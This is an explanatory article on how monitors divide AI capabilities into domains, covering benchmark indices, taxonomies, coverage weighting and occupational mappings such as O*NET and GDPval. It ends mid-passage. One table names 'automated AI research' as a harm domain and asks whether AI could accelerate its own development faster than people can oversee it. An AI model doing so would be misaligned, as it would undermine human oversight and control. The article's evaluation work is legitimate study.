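# How to divide AI capabilities into domains for monitoring

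## What it means to divide AI capabilities into domains

Capability monitoring is the regular tracking of what AI systems can do. Governments use it to write rules for the technology, AI companies use it to decide whether a new model is safe to release, and economists use it to estimate which jobs will change. Before running a test, each group has to decide which separate capabilities to track.

Monitors commonly divide AI capabilities in one of four ways, which lead to different descriptions of the same systems. The division can be by the subject of the tests (mathematics, coding, law), by the tasks people do in their occupations, by the mental abilities psychologists have identified in humans, or by the harm a capability could enable, such as help with building a biological weapon.

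A *capability* is something an AI system can do. A *propensity* is what the system tends to do when it could act in several ways. For example, a model may be able to write a persuasive lie but almost never write one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully demonstrating it. A test shows only performance, so nobody observes a capability directly. The usual test is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks, called *items*, with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. In practice, then, monitors divide capabilities by deciding which items count as evidence about the same thing.

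### Why one score is not enough

A monitor needs more than one good test because success at one task doesn't reliably predict success at others. Computers reached superhuman level at chess in the late 1990s, but AI took another 20 years to reach human level at Go, a board game that looks similar. Hernández-Orallo uses this case in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* to argue that performance on a particular task is a poor guide to what else AI can do. The chess and Go programs used completely different methods. Today's general models transfer far more between tasks than those programs did, which weakens the argument but doesn't remove it. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a framework for documenting AI evaluations, gives the example of an evaluation that measures mathematical problem-solving rigorously but doesn't measure creative writing or robustness. Since nobody can list everything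 a general model might do, let alone test it, a monitor has to sample. Dividing capabilities into domains helps the monitor choose what to test, much as dividing voters by region helps a pollster choose whom to call.

The sampling matters more because AI systems have a *jagged profile*: they are strong in some domains and weak in others that people would expect to go together. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) describes one form of this, "ability inversion", in which a model does well on tasks people regard as advanced but poorly on elementary ones such as counting. The studies it cites for the elementary failures date from 2024, so those particular failures may well be gone. Even so, somebody has to check whether a model that can solve hard integrals can also count, which we would take for granted in a person.

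An average over domains also hides which domains changed. Suppose a model scores 50 in each of ten domains, and its successor scores 90 in one and 50 in the other nine. The average rises from 50 to 54, as it would if the new model had gained four points in every domain. If the large gain is in, say, finding security flaws in software, the two cases call for very different responses.

The score in each domain depends on how hard its items are. *Beyond the high score* (2025) raises this problem for any dataset divided into parts. A model that scores 80% in coding and 60% in law may have faced easier coding items. The scores also do not carry over to a new test unless it has the same domains at the same difficulty. It is much safer to compare two models on the same items within one domain than to compare one model's scores across domains.

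### Taxonomy, granularity and coverage

A *taxonomy* is a list or tree of categories meant to cover a whole field. The designers of O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, cite Fleishman and Quaintance's *Taxonomies of human performance* (1984) to explain that a taxonomy summarizes information about many objects by assigning them to a smaller number of categories. They say building one takes three steps: deciding which objects to describe, choosing descriptors that show how those objects are alike or different, and setting rules for grouping them. With AI, most of the disagreement is over which descriptors to choose. Two monitors can agree on what an item is but disagree on whether to record its subject matter or its danger.

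A *domain* is a category of capability that a monitor tracks and reports separately. A *tracked category* is a domain that covers a type of dangerous capability that a developer has committed to test for or that a law requires testing for. *Granularity* is how fine the categories are, from a few broad ones to thousands of narrow ones. One taxonomy can have several levels. For example, Fang and colleagues sort language model capabilities into 14 domains and split those into 91 subskills. Some schemes also record a *demand level* for each item, which rates how much of a given ability the item requires.

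A *crosswalk* is a table that matches the categories of one taxonomy to those of another, so that someone who groups capabilities by occupation can also use a result filed under "coding". The categories rarely match one to one. For example, many occupations involve coding, and most of those also involve a lot of other work.

*Coverage* is the share of a taxonomy's categories that at least one test reaches. The basic form counts every category equally:

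$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of categories reached by at least one test}}{\text{number of all categories}}$$

The weighted form gives each category $i$ a weight $w_i$, for instance the number of people who work in an occupation, or the damage that experts expect from misuse of a capability:

$$\text{weighted coverage} = \frac{\sum_i w_i t_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $t_i$ is 1 if at least one test reaches category $i$ and 0 if none does. With equal weights this reduces to the basic form.

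If a taxonomy has ten occupational categories and four of them have a test, basic coverage is 40%. If those four employ 70% of the workforce, coverage weighted by employment is 70%. If they are also occupations in which AI could do little damage, coverage weighted by potential harm might be 5%. All three figures are correct, so a coverage figure means very little without its taxonomy and weights. The formula can also overstate coverage, because one easy item on contract law is enough to count "law" as covered.

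### What a monitor wants from a taxonomy

An ideal taxonomy for monitoring would cover every important capability, with little overlap between categories so that one success isn't counted twice. Every category would be testable, and different people would put the same item in the same category. The categories would stay fixed for years, because a trend line needs a constant definition. They would also be relevant to decisions that people have to make.

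Most of the criteria on this list are older than the testing of language models. *Development of a Taxonomy of Human Performance* (Wheaton, 1968) reviewed about 50 studies and papers on classifying human tasks and arrived at similar criteria: reliable descriptions, classes that exclude one another, a place for every case, and classes that have some consequence for behavior. Wheaton's list leaves out stability because Wheaton thought that the continuing search for exclusive and exhaustive classes drives the "constant revision" of healthy classification systems. Psychologists organizing a literature could tolerate such revision, but it makes progress harder to track, because moving the debugging items out of "coding" and into a new domain will change the coding score even if no model has changed.

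A list of domains also tends to become too long to use as it gets more complete and its domains more cleanly separated. Hernández-Orallo describes this tension in a taxonomy built with Karina Vold by merging lists from human psychology, animal cognition and AI. Their main rule was to separate two abilities if a system, natural or artificial, could conceivably master one while failing at the other. This sensible rule would split almost anything if applied strictly, since a model could conceivably be good at Python and bad at Fortran. They stopped at 14 abilities and accepted some omissions, such as the processing of smells. Wheaton shows how quickly strict separation multiplies classes. If $n$ yes-or-no descriptors define the classes, there are $2^n$ possible classes, so four descriptors give 16 and twenty give more than a million. In the extreme case, each class holds a single task, and the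 taxonomy has no overlaps but no longer summarizes anything.

Fang and colleagues instead use 14 domains of cognition, from perception to moral reasoning, that they say aren't meant to be mutually exclusive. This allows broad coverage, but anyone who adds up results across the domains may count the same item several times. They also excluded human abilities with no meaningful counterpart in a language model's behavior, such as fine motor control. This keeps every category testable but omits abilities that matter to anyone who also monitors robots.

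Another option is to classify each test item by two lists at once. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese language models, gives each item a knowledge domain and a cognitive capability. A mathematics question from the gaokao, China's university entrance examination, is labeled education and reasoning, while a question on medical ethics is labeled medicine and knowledge. The two labels are meant to help tell whether a model failed for lack of subject knowledge or for lack of reasoning. However, the mix of capabilities differs between domains. About two thirds of the 32,156 science and education items test logical reasoning, while about 60% of the 30,248 healthcare items test retrieval of knowledge, so comparing the total scores for these domains partly compares reasoning with recall. The labels also still depend on the labeler's judgment, since many people would classify a question on medical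 ethics as reasoning.

Relevance to decisions conflicts with stability because decisions change. Wheaton argues that a classification built for one application serves that application best, but each new application then needs its own, and translating between them would be "difficult if not impossible." A regulator's list of dangers has this weakness. The technical vocabulary of AI research is also unstable. Hernández-Orallo, in a chapter of the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, notes that its domains follow the underlying techniques, which have changed a great deal within a few decades. The chapter found no standard taxonomy of AI abilities, and according to the volume's summary, nobody had yet systematically classified the many benchmarks and competitions.

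### Four ways to describe a task

Psychologists faced a version of this problem when they tried to apply laboratory findings about human performance to factories and the armed forces. Fleishman directed a research program on it that produced Wheaton's report and later formed the basis of his 1984 book with Quaintance. The report follows Hackman's *Toward Understanding the Role of Tasks in Behavioral Research* (1968) in setting out four bases for classifying tasks. They are easiest to see in a single example, and a useful one for AI is finding out why a training run failed and fixing it. A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data. It can fail because of a bug in the code, corrupted data, a faulty machine or a badly chosen setting, and these causes often produce similar symptoms.

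*Behavior description* records what the performer actually does. Here that means opening log files, changing lines of code and restarting the run. Wheaton points out that any fairly complex task involves a great many such activities, with no obvious rule for choosing the ones that matter. Hackman made the deeper objection that researchers usually want to know how tasks affect behavior, and they can't find out if they have defined the tasks by that behavior.

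*Behavior requirements* are the functions a performer should or must carry out for the task to succeed. For the failed run, they would include scanning the logs, interpreting cues, holding several possible causes in memory and deciding which to check. The psychologist R. B. Miller, who proposed a list of this kind, admitted that its definitions were ambiguous when applied to real activities.

*Ability requirements* are the relatively lasting traits that the task draws on, such as reasoning or perceptual speed. Psychologists find these by factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. A researcher then has to name each group. Wheaton warned that even trained judges might have trouble telling which of the named abilities a new task requires.

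*Task characteristics* are properties of the task itself, such as its goal, instructions and materials, regardless of who performs it. For the failed run, they include the number of log files and the computing time for each new attempt. Wheaton preferred this basis but conceded that there is no natural limit to the number of characteristics one could record.

Today's schemes for dividing AI capabilities draw heavily on these four bases. Benchmark subjects mostly follow task characteristics, so an item counts as coding because its materials are code. Occupational taxonomies rely largely on descriptions of what people do at work, and taxonomies based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human mental abilities, follow ability requirements. Terms used in AI such as planning, recognition and inference reflect required functions. Division by harm doesn't really derive from any of the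 four. It is closer to Wheaton's classification for a single application, in which tasks can share a class without resembling each other.

### One success, four questions

Suppose a model now repairs the failed training run. The four schemes file that success as follows.

| Division by | Category | Items filed beside it | Question the success raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark subject | Coding | Repairing a web application | How does this model compare with others at programming? |
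| Occupational task | Work of a computer research scientist | Designing an experiment, writing up results | How much of this job can AI now do? |
| Human mental ability | Reasoning | Solving a logic puzzle, diagnosing an illness | Will the same strength show on problems outside computing? |
| Harm | Automated AI research | Inventing a better training method | Could AI speed up its own development faster than people can oversee it? |

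The domain in which a result is filed determines what a monitor does next. If a model repairs a failed training run and the result is filed under "coding", it is one more correct answer among perhaps thousands and barely changes the score. An economist would want to know how much of a research scientist's week is spent repairing training runs, and whether the model can also do the rest of the job. Under "automated AI research", the same result might be reason enough to test the model further before anyone releases it.

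"Reasoning" is the most doubtful label of the four, because it depends on how the model succeeded. A person who repairs a training run has usually worked out what went wrong. A model with enough computing time could try several hundred settings until one worked, without ever identifying the cause. Both repairs count equally when monitoring coding, but only finding the cause is evidence of reasoning. To tell the two apart, the monitor has to read the record of what the model did, because a pass-or-fail score doesn't show how it succeeded.

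Each taxonomy also has other categories that could fit the item. Another rater might choose "use of software tools" instead of coding, or planning instead of reasoning. If no other test had reached the four chosen categories before, this one item would raise coverage in all four taxonomies, even though the evidence is a single repaired training run.

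## Dividing by benchmark subject and skill

The simplest way to divide AI capabilities is to group existing tests under headings such as mathematics, coding, science, language and agents (systems that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser). Much of the appeal is that somebody else has already written the questions, worked out the correct answers and chosen a scoring rule, so a monitor only has to run the tests and sort the results.

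Benchmarks are cheap to run. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests treating a benchmark as too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days, and reports that four of the best-known benchmarks stay within both limits. New results also come out often, because developers use them to advertise new models. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) found that 112 of 139 model releases by eleven developers in 2025 highlighted at least one benchmark.

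Monitors can also compare benchmark scores over years, even though few benchmarks stay useful that long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out a way to put many models and benchmarks on one scale, and the research group Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method resembles item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula for the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$:

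$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

The formula compares how capable the model is, $C_m$, with how hard the benchmark is, $D_b$. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise as models become more capable. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The difficulties are estimated from models' scores rather than set by hand. If several models have taken both an old test and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is. This makes it possible to compare a model from 2023 that took only old tests with a model from 2026 that took only new ones. The index currently draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

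Grouping benchmarks by subject can also reveal differences that a general score hides. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared the general scores of Anthropic's Claude models with their separate scores on software and mathematics benchmarks. Most generations did better in software than their general scores suggested and worse in mathematics, although two recent models had nearly closed the mathematics gap. These differences are useful to know when choosing a model for programming.

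### How two trackers form their headings

Epoch AI started with two individual tests and added subject headings later. The tests were GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MATH Level 5, the hardest part of a collection of competition problems. Epoch AI chose them because they were convenient to run, still difficult enough and already in wide use. To produce a score for a subject, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in that subject. A model needs results on at least two of those benchmarks.

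These subject scores can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than software engineering over several years, which is what many people would look for in a chart with a separate line for each subject. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the scaling makes every subject rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The scores can still show that one family of models is unusually good at mathematics, or that a new model has made a sudden jump.

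Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, gives four headings equal weight in its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests for version 5.0.1:

| Heading (25% each) | Tests and their share of the whole index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, long business projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, workflows across business software (5%); GDP.pdf, questions about long professional documents (5%) |
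| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, changes to open-source software (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0, tasks on a command line (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science, scientific tasks on a command line (15%); CritPt v2, hard physics problems (10%) |
| General | AA-Omniscience, factual knowledge and avoiding made-up answers (15%); HLE-Diamond, hard academic questions (10%) |

Some of the boundaries are debatable. In both Terminal-Bench and Terminal-Bench-Science, a model works on a command line and automatic checks decide whether it passes, but the first counts as coding and the second as science. The "general" heading also mixes capability with propensity, because a fifth of it rewards a low rate of made-up answers, which depends partly on whether a model tends to admit that it doesn't know. The index has no mathematics heading. Artificial Analysis reports mathematical tests separately, so a model could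 become much better at mathematics with little direct effect on its index score.

The index's contents also change quickly. Tests that made up 54% of version 4.1, according to the weights Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June, no longer count. Version 4.0 had already dropped MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, along with a mathematics competition and a set of competitive programming problems, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Index scores from different versions therefore can't be compared. For comparisons over years, Artificial Analysis has a separate Progress Index, which uses item response theory, as Epoch AI does. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* also regroups the benchmarks by profession, such as law or finance, so one test result can count toward several headings.

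### A proposal for European regulators

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Someone has to decide which models meet that definition. Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote their proposal for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which published it as an outside study that doesn't represent the Commission's position.

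They propose a basket of six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, HumanEval (short programming problems), and parts of two agent benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) and MLE-bench (machine learning engineering). A benchmark should be generally accepted, publicly available and affordable, and it should either measure general capabilities or add skills that the rest of the basket lacks. It also shouldn't be *saturated*, meaning that the leading models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. They count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its ceiling.

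To combine the results, they use principal component analysis. The regulator keeps a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and the method finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much as possible of the variation among the models. The worked example, with 33 models and only the first four benchmarks, gives this formula, in which each result runs from 0 to 1:

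$$\text{score} = 2.60\,\text{MMLU-Pro} + 3.27\,\text{GPQA} + 2.30\,\text{MATH} + 1.98\,\text{HumanEval} - 5.25$$

The multipliers differ mostly because scores are more widely spread on some tests than on others. Once the scores are on a common scale, each benchmark contributes between 23% and 26%. The example uses the 0.99 scored by OpenAI's GPT-4o as the threshold for high-impact capabilities, but the regulator would choose the actual threshold. Testing would proceed in stages to save money. For instance, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests.

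Because benchmarks and models change so fast, Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the basket, the thresholds and the testing instructions every six months. A group of experts from several disciplines could oversee the selection of tests, though this would give a few people a lot of influence over what "general" capability means.

The proposal uses subjects to make one number more representative and doesn't report them separately. In the example, that number explains 69% of the variation among models, and removing any one benchmark barely changes their order (the rank correlation stays between 0.91 and 0.93, where 1 means an identical order). This stability is reassuring for a regulator who needs a yes or no, but it also suggests that each subject adds little to the ranking. I would be cautious about the exact figures.

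 DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, came third from last because it kept running out of its output allowance before submitting an answer.

### Missing tests and saturated tests

A subject can have a heading only if someone has built a test for it. Epoch AI had to add 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to produce a cybersecurity score, because its general pool contained almost none. Until then, a large gain in hacking ability could have barely changed the general index. The shortage reflected which tests Epoch AI had collected, not the importance of cybersecurity.

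Popular benchmarks lean toward subjects with answers that are easy to check. Baack and colleagues classify ten of the 15 benchmarks that developers highlighted most in 2025 as testing mathematics at least in part. Developers also choose which results to advertise. Of the 231 benchmarks in the dataset, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% in only one release. This weakens the claim that benchmark scores are easy to compare, unless an independent tracker runs the same tests on every model.

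A heading can then lose its value within months if its benchmark saturates. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of extremely difficult mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

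Epoch AI found errors in 40% of the original Tier 4 problems, so a perfect model could have scored only about 60%, and the early score of 5% is equivalent to about 8% on an error-free test. The rise is still very large after this adjustment. But the errors also show a weakness in any fixed rule for saturation, because a model that solved every valid problem in the original version would have seemed to have 40 points left to gain. Hobbhahn and colleagues allow for this by letting the regulator lower a benchmark's ceiling, but the regulator can do so only after someone has found the errors.

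Epoch AI's formula shows why a saturated test barely distinguishes between models. For the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, Epoch AI estimates a slope of 0.21. At that slope, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%, and a model ten points more capable should score 89%. If the weaker model is already 20 points above the test's difficulty, the same ten-point lead raises the expected score only from 98.5% to 99.8%, a difference that a few mislabeled items could hide.

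A saturated test still shows that leading models can do everything on it, which may be all a monitor needs to know about a dangerous capability. To follow further progress, the monitor has to add a harder test, and the subject heading then means something different. Epoch AI, for example, moved from competition problems to FrontierMath in its mathematics testing. Item response theory can adjust for the extra difficulty, but only by assuming that both tests measure the same underlying capability.

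### Whether the headings measure what they name

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined it in 445 benchmarks for language models. The review began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and screening by an AI model left 522. A team of 29 experts then read these, kept 445 and answered questions about how each benchmark defined its subject, chose its items, scored answers and justified its claims.

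Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the concept had many possible definitions or no clear one. In 61.2% of cases the benchmark treated its subject as a combination of several abilities. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from readily available datasets. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and just 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

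These figures depend on judgment. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 articles, their agreement was only moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences, including some that trackers now rely on. A missing justification also doesn't prove that a test is bad. The more serious problem for headings is that a single item can require several skills. Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems that require reading comprehension, logical reasoning and arithmetic. A wrong answer filed under "mathematics" may therefore come from misreading the question. ADeLe, a project that rates the abilities each item demands, likewise found that benchmarks often measure something other than their label.

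Developers don't apply skill labels consistently. Baack and colleagues found that developers present the same benchmark as evidence of different skills in different releases, sometimes within one company.

A more direct check is whether tests with the same label rank models alike. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks and analyzed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate capabilities, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark. Capability benchmarks often did not show this pattern, with summarization as the exception.

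The individual answers showed a similar pattern. Desai and colleagues tested whether giving each model a separate ability score for each of two benchmarks predicted its answers better than one shared score. On their measure of accuracy, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Separate scores improved accuracy by an average of 0.016 when both benchmarks tested reasoning, and by 0.011 when one tested reasoning and the other knowledge. By this measure, reasoning tests had slightly less in common with each other than with knowledge tests.

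Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. A heading whose tests all use one format is therefore harder to trust, because some models may simply be better at that format.

These results don't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing. Children's height and vocabulary correlate strongly across a school because both increase with age, but they are still different things. Better models likewise tend to be better at everything, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove this general effect. They also left out tasks with more than one exchange, which excludes most work by agents. Still, their findings put the burden of proof on anyone who reports reasoning and knowledge as separate lines. Epoch AI's results for Claude are the kind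 of evidence that would help, because they show models doing better in one subject than their general level predicts.

### Deriving categories from the items

One reply to these problems is to stop choosing headings in advance and let the items determine them. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, built a method that turns any existing benchmark into a tree of capabilities, in four steps:

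1. A language model reads each item and describes the capability it requires, without mentioning the item's specific content.
2. Another model converts each description into a list of numbers, arranged so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm divides all the items into groups with similar descriptions. It tries different numbers of groups and keeps the division that separates them best. It then divides each group again, and continues until each item has its own branch.
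4. Working upward from the items, a language model writes a description for each group that summarizes the groups below it.

The method then calculates a model's score for every group in the tree. To find weaknesses, it starts at the top and checks whether the score is significantly below a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 60%, a model with a true accuracy of 60% would get 49 or fewer of 100 items right less than 2% of the time, so a result of 49 suggests a real weakness. Five right out of ten would be weak evidence, since such a model would do that badly or worse about 37% of the time. The method reports a group only if its larger subgroups are weak too. For example, if a model is poor at abstract algebra but good at basic arithmetic, the report shouldn't list all of algebra as a weakness.

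On the MATH competition problems, the tree revealed differences that a single score would hide. GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of items on counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those on analyzing geometric relationships with trigonometry. Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two other automatic methods on MATH and on a collection of real user conversations. Models did worse on the groups of items EvalTree found than on those the other methods found, and EvalTree was generally better at recovering weaknesses that the researchers had planted in artificial results. The researchers also trained a small model on new mathematics problems aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree had found. Its accuracy rose 2.5 times as much as it did with general mathematics problems, which is fairly good evidence that the categories were useful in practice.

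The tree also exposed a problem with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In a group of items labeled ethical and inclusive communication, two much weaker models ranked well above GPT-4. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused. GPT-4's low ranking therefore largely reflected its propensity to refuse rather than weak communication. Someone monitoring only a broad "language" heading would probably have missed this.

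EvalTree still depends partly on human categories, because it groups items by a language model's descriptions of them. It doesn't check whether models that succeed on one item in a group tend to succeed on the others, so two items can share a branch just because their descriptions are similar. Grouping by performance gives a very different result. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that earlier studies of this kind found only one to three main factors behind benchmark scores. EvalTree also puts each item on a single branch, so a word problem that requires both reading and arithmetic has to go under one of them.

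A monitor who wanted stable categories could build a tree once and keep it. When Zeng and colleagues placed items from a separate collection of college mathematics on the tree they had built from MATH, models generally stayed weak in the groups where they had been weak before. But the method can divide only the items it receives, so a tree built from mathematics problems will have no branch for cybersecurity and no sign that one is missing. To find such gaps, a monitor needs a list of capabilities drawn up independently of existing tests.

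## Dividing by occupation and work task

Lists of occupations are independent of AI tests because people drew them up for other purposes. The US Department of Labor launched the O*NET database in 1998 to help with career guidance, workforce planning and getting unemployed people back to work, according to *A database for a changing economy*, a review of O*NET. It includes roofing because people do that work for a living, whether or not any AI benchmark covers it. A monitor who starts from benchmark subjects might never notice the kinds of work that benchmarks omit.

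The Bureau of Labor Statistics also counts how many people work in each occupation and what they earn, so a monitor can weight occupations and estimate how much paid work a new capability affects. Any two people who weight occupations by total wages will get much the same answer. Benchmark subjects have no comparable data, so an index has to choose its own weights, as Artificial Analysis did when it gave coding 25%. The list of occupations also covers almost the whole economy, so a developer can't leave out the work its models do badly without others noticing.

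### How O*NET describes work

O*NET describes work at several levels of detail, with a separate list of the abilities that workers need.

| Level | Number of entries | What an entry describes |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 1,016 (923 with detailed data) | A job that many people hold |
| Task statements | 18,838 | A duty within one occupation |
| Detailed work activities | Over 2,000 | Similar tasks from one or more occupations |
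| Intermediate work activities | 332 | A group of detailed activities |
| General work activities | 41 | A broad kind of work, such as analyzing information |
| Abilities (separate list) | 52 | A lasting trait, such as manual dexterity |

The task count comes from O*NET's *Task Statements*, and researchers often round it to 20,000. O*NET currently lists 325 intermediate activities, while recent studies use 332.

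Each task statement belongs to one occupation, so two occupations that involve the same work have separate entries for it. For example, the government's wage statistics treat special education teachers in kindergartens and elementary schools as one occupation, but O*NET treats them as two. The two task lists have 60 entries in total, but 17 tasks appear on both, so only 43 are distinct. The detailed work activities connect such duplicates across the database. O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* contains 24,087 links between tasks and these activities, or about 1.3 per task.

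Workers and occupational experts rate how relevant, important and frequent each task is. A task counts as "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3 out of 5. The rest are "supplemental". The frequency ratings let a researcher distinguish tasks that a teacher does throughout the day from those done once a year.

The programme updates the database every quarter, but each release changes only part of it. According to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the August 2026 release added new task ratings for 205 occupations and emerging tasks for 49. The three releases before it, going back to December 2025, list no new task ratings and changed other material, such as workers' interests. At one such update a year, covering all 923 occupations would take about four and a half years. The programme also reorganized the whole database in May 2026 under three headings (worker,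 job and market) and published a crosswalk for people who had built on the old structure.

### From AI to occupations

In June 2026 the programme published its own review of how researchers estimate AI's effect on work. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) covers 19 core studies, 16 of which used O*NET data. Most of the studies start with either what AI can do or what people use it for. They connect this to some element of work, such as a task, and then combine the results into a score for each occupation.

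| Route to the occupation | Studies | Example of the method |
|---|---|---|
| From AI capabilities, through tasks | 7 | Judge whether AI could halve the time a task takes |
| From AI use, through tasks | 4 | Sort chatbot conversations by the task they help with |
| From AI capabilities, through knowledge, skills or abilities | 4 | Judge which abilities relate to image recognition |
| From AI capabilities, through job postings | 4 | Count the postings that ask for AI skills |

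*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2024) takes the route from capabilities through tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether access to a language model would cut the time for a task by at least half. Let $D$ be the share of an occupation's tasks that the model could speed up this much on its own, and $T$ the share for which it would need additional software. The study gives three scores:

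$$\alpha = D \qquad \beta = D + 0.5\,T \qquad \zeta = D + T$$

Suppose an occupation has ten tasks, all of them core, and the model could speed up three on its own and four more with extra software. The occupation scores 30%, 50% or 70%, depending on whether the researcher gives no, half or full credit for the tasks that need extra software, which may not exist yet. (Core tasks count twice as much as supplemental ones, but this occupation has only core tasks.) In this case, the choice of formula matters at least as much as the choice of taxonomy.

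Studies of AI use rely on records instead of such judgments. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) sorted millions of conversations with Claude into O*NET tasks and calculated what share of each occupation's tasks appeared. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) did something similar with Microsoft's Copilot, using the 332 intermediate activities, but separated the user's goal from the AI's action. If someone asks how to repair a printer, the user's goal is to repair it and the AI's action is to explain how. Counting both as "repairing equipment" would credit the chatbot with the user's work.

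Putka and colleagues found weaknesses in both kinds of evidence. A nurse may not know what current AI can do, and an AI researcher may not know what nursing involves. Averaging many ratings cancels out individual quirks but doesn't correct for a gap in knowledge that all the raters share. Collecting human ratings for more than 800 occupations is also slow and expensive. Usage records show what people actually do, but they come from chat applications, only one of the ways to use AI at work. Job postings change quickly and reveal differences between jobs in the same occupation, but employers write them partly as advertisements and follow no common standard. This criticism of job postings seems fair, although the O*NET programme has an interest in preferring its own data.

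Putka and colleagues' broadest complaint is that nearly everyone scores jobs task by task. A job also includes what psychologists call contextual performance, such as helping a colleague or mentoring new staff. They expect AI to affect this less than it affects tasks, and suspect that earlier studies have therefore overstated how much of a job AI can take over. They have no measurements to support this prediction yet. They also point out that tasks depend on each other, so an AI system that can do every task on a list separately may still be unable to do the job.

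They propose 16 indices for O*NET to consider. Most come in pairs, one for *automation*, in which AI acts without human approval, and one for *augmentation*, in which AI assists a person who remains responsible.

| Part of the job | The four proposed indices |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | Whether AI has the required knowledge; whether it has the required skill; whether a listed software skill involves AI; whether a skill in job postings involves AI |
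| Task performance | Automation and augmentation of single tasks; automation and augmentation of a whole occupation's tasks |
| Contextual performance | Automation and augmentation of single behaviors; automation and augmentation of a whole occupation's behaviors |
| Overall performance | Automation and augmentation of whole occupations; automation and augmentation of jobs as described in postings |

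Several language models would produce the ratings by reading O*NET's descriptions or job postings, and the programme would average the results over models and repeated runs. Updating an index would only require rerunning the prompts. O*NET has no list of contextual behaviors, so language models would also have to write one.

This would solve the cost problem but only partly solve the knowledge problem. A language model may not know what systems newer than its training data can do, so Putka and colleagues suggest briefing it on the current state of AI. Models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes, and their agreement would then look like reliability. The planned comparisons with independent experts would help detect these shared mistakes. But because none of the 16 indices requires an AI system to do any work, they are educated guesses for the purpose of monitoring capabilities,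 and are most useful for deciding what to test.

### How GDPval chose its tasks

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* tests models on work tasks. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP. They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in that occupation. In each sector, they then looked for the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the highest total wages.

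To decide what was digital, they had GPT-4o label each O*NET task as digital or not. They gave each task $i$ a weight $w_i$, the average of its ratings for relevance, importance and frequency after putting all three on the same scale. An occupation qualified if

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i} \geq 0.60$$

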